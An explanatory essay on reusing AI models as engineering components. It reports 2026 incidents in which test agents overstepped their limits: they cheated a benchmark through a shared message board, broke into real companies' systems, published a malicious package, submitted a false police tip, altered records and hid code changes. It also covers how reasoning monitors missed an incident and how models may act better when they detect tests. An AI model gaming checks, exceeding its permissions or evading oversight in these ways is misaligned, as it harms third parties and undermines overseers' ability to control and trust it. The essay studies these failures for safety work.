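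In earlier tests of agents, Anthropic put leading models into invented workplaces, where some resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage. It has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. In 2026 it published new case studies from simulated deployments, in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. The improvement on the old scenarios therefore did not extend to every new one. The case studies had no chat version for comparison, so they don't measure the effect of adding tools.

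### Test environments that were more connected than assumed

Developers often test a model's hacking ability with its usual safeguards switched off, to find out what the underlying model can do. They rely on isolation to prevent harm instead. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The assumption of use is that the model can't reach anything outside that network. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that this assumption had been false.

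OpenAI ran its agents in separate *sandboxes*, computing environments meant to contain whatever happens inside them. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

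Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, explains that the sandboxes shared an internal store of software files. On 8 July one agent began using it as a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually joined, and within four hours they had a general method for cheating on the benchmark they were taking. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

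Two assumptions had failed, that the agents could not reach the outside world and that they could not reach each other. It is easy to underrate the importance of contact between agents. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to cheat. Among 1,200 isolated agents, about one would find it and the rest would carry on as normal. If they share a message board, one discovery is enough for all of them, and the probability that at least one agent makes it is

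1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

A test of a single agent would almost always look fine.

The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The investigators did not examine agents' use of unsanctioned message boards during training since May, which OpenAI has described. Their agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes, so they could not judge whether those fixes would prevent a repeat.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had exploited an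 unknown software flaw to get out, Anthropic's models used a connection that nobody knew was there.

Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name and gained access to several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In a third case, an experimental model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it stopped. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

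Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from October, covers less serious cases, some involving US government websites. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one of these cases, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. It came across a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip. The testers had meant the model to use live pages, so isolation was not the problem. They had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out. The police treated the tip as spam. Other models worked around restrictions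 on paid data or used link-shortening services to get past a web-fetching tool's limits.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had also deliberately left internet access on. In its tests, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

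| Tests | Assumption that failed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests | The test machines had no internet connection | A filter blocks attempts to use unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a person; outside test builders must meet new requirements |
| Anthropic's web tasks | The list of forbidden actions covered the harmful ones | Anthropic turned off live internet access for internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works |
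| AISI's hacking tests | With the internet on, the model would stay within the exercise | AISI no longer enables internet access as standard |

The filter described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* is the most useful of these changes because it doesn't depend on the network being configured correctly. Turning off internet access is also effective, but it makes the tests less like the settings in which customers use the model.

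### How the models behaved once isolation had failed

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were mainly an operational failure, because it had told the models that they were in a simulation and they had acted accordingly. In September, after a longer investigation, it withdrew much of this explanation. It now thought that the models had interpreted evidence in a way that favoured carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly.

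The change of mind came partly from experiments in which researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and restarted it from a point in the original record. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In another experiment, the researchers took individual results that the model had seen during the incident and showed them to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier record. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model and the evidence were the same, so the difference must have come from what preceded the evidence. The runs in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, far longer than most tests. The experiment is good evidence that a model that judges well in a short test may not do so in a long task,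 although it doesn't separate the effect of the record's length from that of its content. A short record that began by claiming everything was simulated might have had some of the same effect.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. It had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The original instructions had not clearly defined what was in scope, and doing so might have prevented much of the harm in this model's case.

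The experimental model stopped by itself when it identified its target as real. Anthropic initially took this as a sign that newer models respond better. But when researchers reran the episode, the model usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck. A single safe run is weak evidence, even when the model gives a good reason for stopping.

A simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident provides better evidence of improvement. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic thinks changes in training caused the drop, and found that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know whether 30% overestimates or underestimates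 how often they would take such actions on the real internet.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed behaviour this severe. Anthropic had never given a model an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope, so the absence of failures in other exercises did not bound the failure rate in this one.

Anthropic found that the filters customers get with its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. A different monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had repeatedly described its environment as simulated in that reasoning. The same error could therefore affect both the model and the monitor, whereas a filter on the model's actions is closer to an independent barrier.

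### How large and how common the changes are

The rates in these cases differ enormously. In Anthropic's first search, 6 runs in 141,006 led to a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. In AISI's tests Mythos 5 went outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, and in the simulated incident it did serious harm about 80% of the time. The measures are not identical, but much of the difference probably comes from how often the dangerous conditions arose:

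P(harm) = P(dangerous conditions) × P(harm | dangerous conditions)

Most of Anthropic's 141,006 runs probably did not combine an open internet connection with a task that the model couldn't complete within the exercise, whereas the simulated incident always did. An integrator can therefore use the low figure only if its product creates those conditions as rarely as those runs did. If a company's agent regularly gets stuck while connected to the internet, its risk is closer to the high figure, though the company would normally have safeguards that the tests left out.

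The high figures are also uncertain. AISI's result comes from only 43 runs of one model in one kind of exercise. If those runs were independent, the result is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 35%.

Severe cases seem to be rare overall. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. This search is the strongest reassuring evidence, but it covers only one kind of failure at one developer, and Anthropic's first search had missed an incident. Waiting for complaints would have been worse, because when Anthropic published its July report, it had reached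 two of the three affected organisations and neither had noticed the break-in.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to log incidents systematically, with independent investigations of the worst. That would help identify the causes. Estimating how often incidents happen would also require counting the deployments in which nothing went wrong. Published reports are a poor sample of deployments because people write them when something goes wrong.

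The other results can't be averaged either, because failing to name an illness and breaking into a company are different kinds of failure, and only the medical trial assigned real users at random. A new setting can also make a model safer, as the clues about authorisation did for Opus 4.7 and as the system prompt on Anthropic's website did for harmful requests. The cases show that the change can be large, and that neither exam scores nor tests with simulated users reliably predict it.

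An integrator can find the largest changes cheaply. If a model goes wrong in 21% of runs in a new setting, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's tests, the chance that 20 trial runs all go well is

0.79²⁰ ≈ 0.9%

so 20 runs would almost certainly reveal the problem, provided that they included the conditions that cause it and that nothing in them could do real harm. A failure that occurs once in 23,500 runs is a different matter. By the 3/*n* rule, an integrator would need about 70,000 clean runs to show that its own rate was no higher than that.

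## Where the comparison between a model and a reused component holds and where it fails

In a trial run, people treat a model like any other reused part by moving it to a new setting and checking whether it still works. The comparison fits models well in some respects and badly in others, and the differences show which engineering methods need to change before anyone applies them to AI.

### Where the comparison holds

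Ariane 4's trajectory kept the horizontal bias value small enough to fit in 16 bits, and nobody recorded that the navigation unit depended on this. The conditions under which a developer trains and tests a model are unstated assumptions of the same kind. If a developer tested a model mainly in English, in short conversations and with its own scaffold, a company that uses it in Portuguese for day-long tasks is assuming that none of those differences matter. The comparison holds well here, but a model's assumptions are harder to find. An engineer could have found the navigation unit's limit by reading its code, but nobody can find a model's limits by reading its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces.

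The comparison is even closer when a reused component loses its protection. The Therac-20's circuits stopped beams that its software had set up wrongly, and AECL reused the software without those circuits. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests and watch for misuse. A company that downloads the weights and runs the model itself may lose that protection unless it builds a replacement, and the model's good record on the developer's service may be largely due to that protection.

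Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) observe in *Threat Modeling for AI* that companies increasingly build on AI components whose inner workings they can barely see, and lack a process for measuring the risk they inherit. They advise these companies to write down and justify their own security assumptions about each component, even a completely closed one. In older industries the component's maker writes the assumptions, but these companies can write their own without waiting for the maker.

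Many AI products also rely on their users to catch errors, as Boeing relied on pilots. Kroll and colleagues cite an Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in 2018. The automated driving system failed to recognise her, and the safety driver, whose job was to step in, was charged with negligent homicide. People who only watch an automatic system tend to lose track of what it is doing, so they make poor backups. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) adds that staff may not feel safe disagreeing with an AI system at work. Errors can also be harder to notice for a chatbot's users than for the 737 MAX's pilots, who had too many alarms, because a chatbot's wrong answer often looks just like a right one.

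### Shared flaws in many products

Ariane 5's two navigation units both failed because they contained the same mistake. Similarly, a model that many companies build on can carry its mistakes into all their products. Suppose 1,000 companies need software for some task, and any one piece of software has a 1% chance of containing a certain dangerous flaw. If each company writes its own, about ten products will have the flaw. If they all use one model, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no product has the flaw and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

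Companies could protect themselves by using different models, if those models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the three wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten choices per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. Using the two most accurate models may therefore be a poor way to get independent answers.

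Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers filling the same job, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had picked interviewees at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because even 20 careful human recruiters would agree that some applicants were unsuitable. More variety among models may be possible, since *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people.

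*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author with the leaderboard study, reanalysed the same leaderboards and allowed for some questions being harder than others. Much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected. But the result also depended on which models the analysis included. When it included only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, they appeared unrelated, because the analysis treated the questions they all got wrong as hard questions.

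For someone who wants a backup, it makes no difference whether two models fail together because they are alike or because the question is hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of questions are easy and each model gets 1% of them wrong, while 10% are hard and each model gets half of them wrong. On any given question the models err independently. Each is then wrong on

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9%

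of all questions, and both are wrong on

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 2.5%

The second model therefore misses more than 40% of the first one's mistakes. Someone who looked only at its overall error rate would expect it to miss 6%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

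In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch program, and found that the programs failed together much more often than expected by chance. The study closest to safety engineering, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), repeated the experiment by giving the specification to 23 AI models, each of which wrote the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening test, and these programs then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs made the same error. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

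Ron and colleagues then tried majority voting, in which three programs run side by side and the answer that at least two of them give counts. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. They take this as strong evidence for voting, but most of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. This alone would give a single program an average of

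18/48 × 419 ≈ 157

failures. A group of three still fails on these inputs if at least two of its members share the error, as happens in 31% of the possible groups:

0.31 × 419 ≈ 131

Voting removed nearly all the individual mistakes but only about a sixth of the failures caused by the shared mistake. The experiment used one specification, and other tasks could give different results. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that existing studies of AI-generated code mainly examine its correctness, diversity and quality, which don't show whether separately generated programs fail independently.

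The comparison with Ariane's twin units therefore holds for products built on one model, and partly holds for products built on different ones.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Engineers could check Ariane's navigation unit against its specification, but no document defines the right output for every input to a general-purpose model. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers do write descriptions of how a model should behave, which guide the people who train and evaluate it. In the notation used for the door lock, S is then a loose description or a statement about rates, such as "answers 95% of these questions correctly", so K and S together make R likely at best. A full specification would not have prevented the accidents at Warsaw or on Ariane 5, because the components met their specifications. But engineers can't fully verify a component without one, and verification is usually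 the part of the job they do best.

The comparison fails more clearly for inputs. Ariane's missing condition was a simple range, but nobody can write an equivalent for a model that accepts free text, because no one knows of limits that separate safe text from unsafe text. A small change of wording can reverse the advice, as it did in the medical trial. The number of possible inputs is not the main obstacle, since horizontal bias was a 64-bit number with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible bit patterns, and two limits still separated its safe values from the unsafe ones. An integrator can make the comparison hold better by replacing the text box with a menu of 40 symptoms, but the model then loses much of its usefulness.

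The FAA's acceptance letter for reusable software lapses if anyone changes the software. Integrators routinely change a model's behaviour by writing prompts, adding tools or training it further. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the developer's safety argument include a margin for such changes. In the paper's sketch, the margin covers a year of better prompts and scaffolds, and further training with more than 10% of the original computing power. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer has to write a new argument.

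A margin like this suits abilities, which tend to grow with effort, better than tendencies, which training can change unintentionally, as in the reward-hacking experiment. The comparison still holds if the integrator tests each combination of model, prompt, tools and training as a separate component.

Being tested doesn't make a valve work better. Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions during official tests, but only because people had programmed them to. A model may learn to distinguish tests from actual use, and behave better in tests, without anyone intending it. Suppose that a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests are informative, so 300 tests without a failure count as 30, and the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 10% instead of 1%. The nine in ten is an invented figure, and the real share is hard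 to measure. Testing with records from actual use should help, because they contain fewer clues that the model is being tested.

The last difference is that an agent can change the system boundary. MCAS could move the stabilizer, but it could not connect itself to another control surface. An agent with enough permissions can install programs, create accounts or reach other companies' computers, as in the 2026 incidents. An integrator may show that the environment satisfies the assumptions, E ⊢ A, and later find that the agent has changed E. Barrett and colleagues add that an agent inside a company could interfere with the safety assessment, for example by making the argument too complicated to follow. The comparison fails outright unless something outside the agent, such as permissions it can't edit, keeps the boundary fixed.

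### What a model and its developer can do that older parts could not

Ariane's navigation unit could not detect that it was in a different rocket. A model can sometimes recognise from a request that it is unsuited to the task, and decline or refer the user to a person. This ability is most valuable for uses that nobody foresaw, because no written list of restrictions will mention them. But this safeguard is not independent, since the same model produces both the mistake and the judgement about whether to continue. In some of Anthropic's incidents, the models carried on despite signs that their targets were real.

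A developer that hosts a model can also watch how people use it and correct every copy within hours. The Army's correction to the Patriot software, by contrast, reached Dhahran a day late. But updates can spread mistakes just as quickly, as CrowdStrike's faulty one did.

The developer also sees only part of how its model is used. It may see a request for code that opens a valve, but not whether the tank behind the valve is full. If customers have downloaded the weights, the developer can't see their requests or correct their copies remotely.

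### Safety claims about models and about uses

Kroll and colleagues argue that people can judge safety only for a whole deployed system. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside the model. A command to open a valve is harmless on a training simulator but may kill someone in a plant. The model can receive the same text in both places, so testing the model alone can't distinguish between them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, take a similar view in a post titled "AI safety is not a model property".

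In reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment, so blanket rules are unhelpful. For example, if a model often writes code with a particular security hole, its developer can fix the problem once so that thousands of integrators don't each have to catch it. Most of the products that will use a model also don't exist yet when its developer decides whether to release it, so the developer needs some safety claim it can assess without them.

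Buhl and colleagues defend claims of this kind in their sketch of a safety case, where they argue that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even when many people use it in open-ended ways. This approach makes most sense for risks such as help with biological weapons. Any user of any product built on the model might be the dangerous one, so assessing a single product isn't enough, but a model that lacks the ability can't provide the help through any of them. The argument's stated scope also includes who can use the model and what safeguards are running, so it covers more than the weights.

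Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for advanced AI leave out much of the safety engineering method they are named after. In aerospace, a safety case develops alongside the design. Engineers trust an engine because of the decisions they made throughout its development as well as its test results. A developer that trains a model first and then looks for dangerous abilities has a much weaker argument. This is a fair criticism of practice, though Buhl and colleagues note that some industries start the safety case before building the system and keep updating it.

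The scope of the claim is a bigger problem for an integrator. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues defines unacceptable risk as a chance of at least 1 in 10 million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more, so the claim would not cover an accident that killed five workers. A clean record could not support the figure either, because the 3/*n* rule would require 30 million years without such an event. The sketch therefore has to rely almost entirely on its argument about the model's abilities.

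Barrett and colleagues propose a component safety justification that would combine the developer's claims about the model with the integrator's claims about its own permissions, staff and equipment. It is weakest where the two arguments meet. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list what an AI product depends on or who is responsible for each interface. Feakins and colleagues warn against splitting a safety case into parts, because decisions at one stage affect the other stages.

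The combined approach still seems the most workable, because it gives both the developer and the integrator something they can do. The other positions are closer to it than they first appear. Kroll and colleagues discuss assurance cases with limited claims as a useful setting for critics, and Buhl and colleagues count safeguards as part of the scope. The remaining disagreement is about how much a claim about the model can contribute. Such a claim may be most of the argument for a tool that drafts e-mails, but it is a small part of the argument for a model that controls machinery.

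### From suggesting code to changing a live plant

A hypothetical chemical plant runs its cooling system on a programmable controller, an industrial computer that reads sensors and operates valves and pumps. For a year, the plant's engineers have used a coding model to suggest changes to the controller's program. They read each suggestion, test it on a simulator and load it while the plant is shut down. The results have been good, so management wants the model to act as an agent that changes the program while the plant is running.

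The year's record belongs to the model, the engineers and the simulator together. Suppose that one suggestion in 10,000 would stop the cooling, that the engineers used 1,000 suggestions a year and that their checks caught 99% of the dangerous ones. The expected number of dangerous changes that reached the plant was then

1,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.01 = 0.001

a year, or one in 1,000 years. An agent that makes 20 changes a day without those checks would produce

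20 × 365 × 1/10,000 = 0.73

a year, or about one every 16 months, although the model is exactly the same.

According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a safety claim for an AI system that acts in the physical world should specify the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools, the operating conditions, who has authority over what, and the acceptable risk. Giving the agent live access changes the tasks, the tools and the authority, so the plant has to recheck many assumptions.

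| Assumption when the model only suggested code | With live access | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Code does nothing until an engineer loads it | False | Control engineers, by reviewing the agent's permissions |
| Engineers and the simulator catch bad changes | False unless the plant keeps both steps | Control engineers, by planting faulty changes and counting how many get through |
| The model handles this kind of code well | Unproven on a running process | The developer, for its own tests; control engineers, through trials on the simulator |
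| The plant's condition stays the same while the model works | False, because temperatures and flows keep changing | Process engineers |
| Restoring the old program undoes a mistake | False once the tank has overheated | Process engineers |
| Nobody hostile can write text that the model reads | Far more important, because the text could now lead to a physical action | Security staff |
| The developer's filters and monitoring are running | False if the plant runs downloaded weights without replacing them | The developer and the plant's IT staff |
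| The model stays the same | An update could change how the agent controls a running plant | The developer, by announcing changes; control engineers, by rerunning their tests |
| Someone would notice a problem in time | Untested | Plant managers, in drills with ordinary operators and realistic alarms |

Only three of the nine checks need anything from the developer, so the plant could start the other six immediately. The row on hostile text is easy to underestimate. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe attacks in which someone influences a model by altering the description of a software tool that the model reads. A comment in this plant's maintenance log might have the same effect.

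Having a second AI model review every change would help. But if the two models shared mistakes, as in the example with easy and hard questions, the reviewer would miss more than 40% of the dangerous changes, and about 0.3 a year would still reach the plant.

The barrier that should not depend on any model is a high-temperature trip, a separate device with its own sensor that stops the flow of chemicals and opens an emergency cooling valve when the tank gets too hot. It doesn't have to judge whether a change to the program was correct. If the trip fails one time in 100 when the plant needs it, the expected number of accidents is

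0.73 × 0.01 ≈ 0.007

a year, or about one in 140 years. That may still be too many where lives are at stake. Keeping the engineers' checks would reduce it further, but at 20 changes a day they would have about seven times as much to review as before and might catch a smaller share.

The calculation is valid only if the agent can't tamper with the trip. A safety engineer should confirm this by trying, from the agent's account, to raise the temperature limit, disable the sensor and edit the trip's test records. The trip also protects against only one hazard. If a bad change could overfill the tank, the plant needs a separate level switch, and someone has to identify that hazard first. Some processes are dangerous to stop suddenly, and if the plant has no safe automatic response, the model should go back to only suggesting code.
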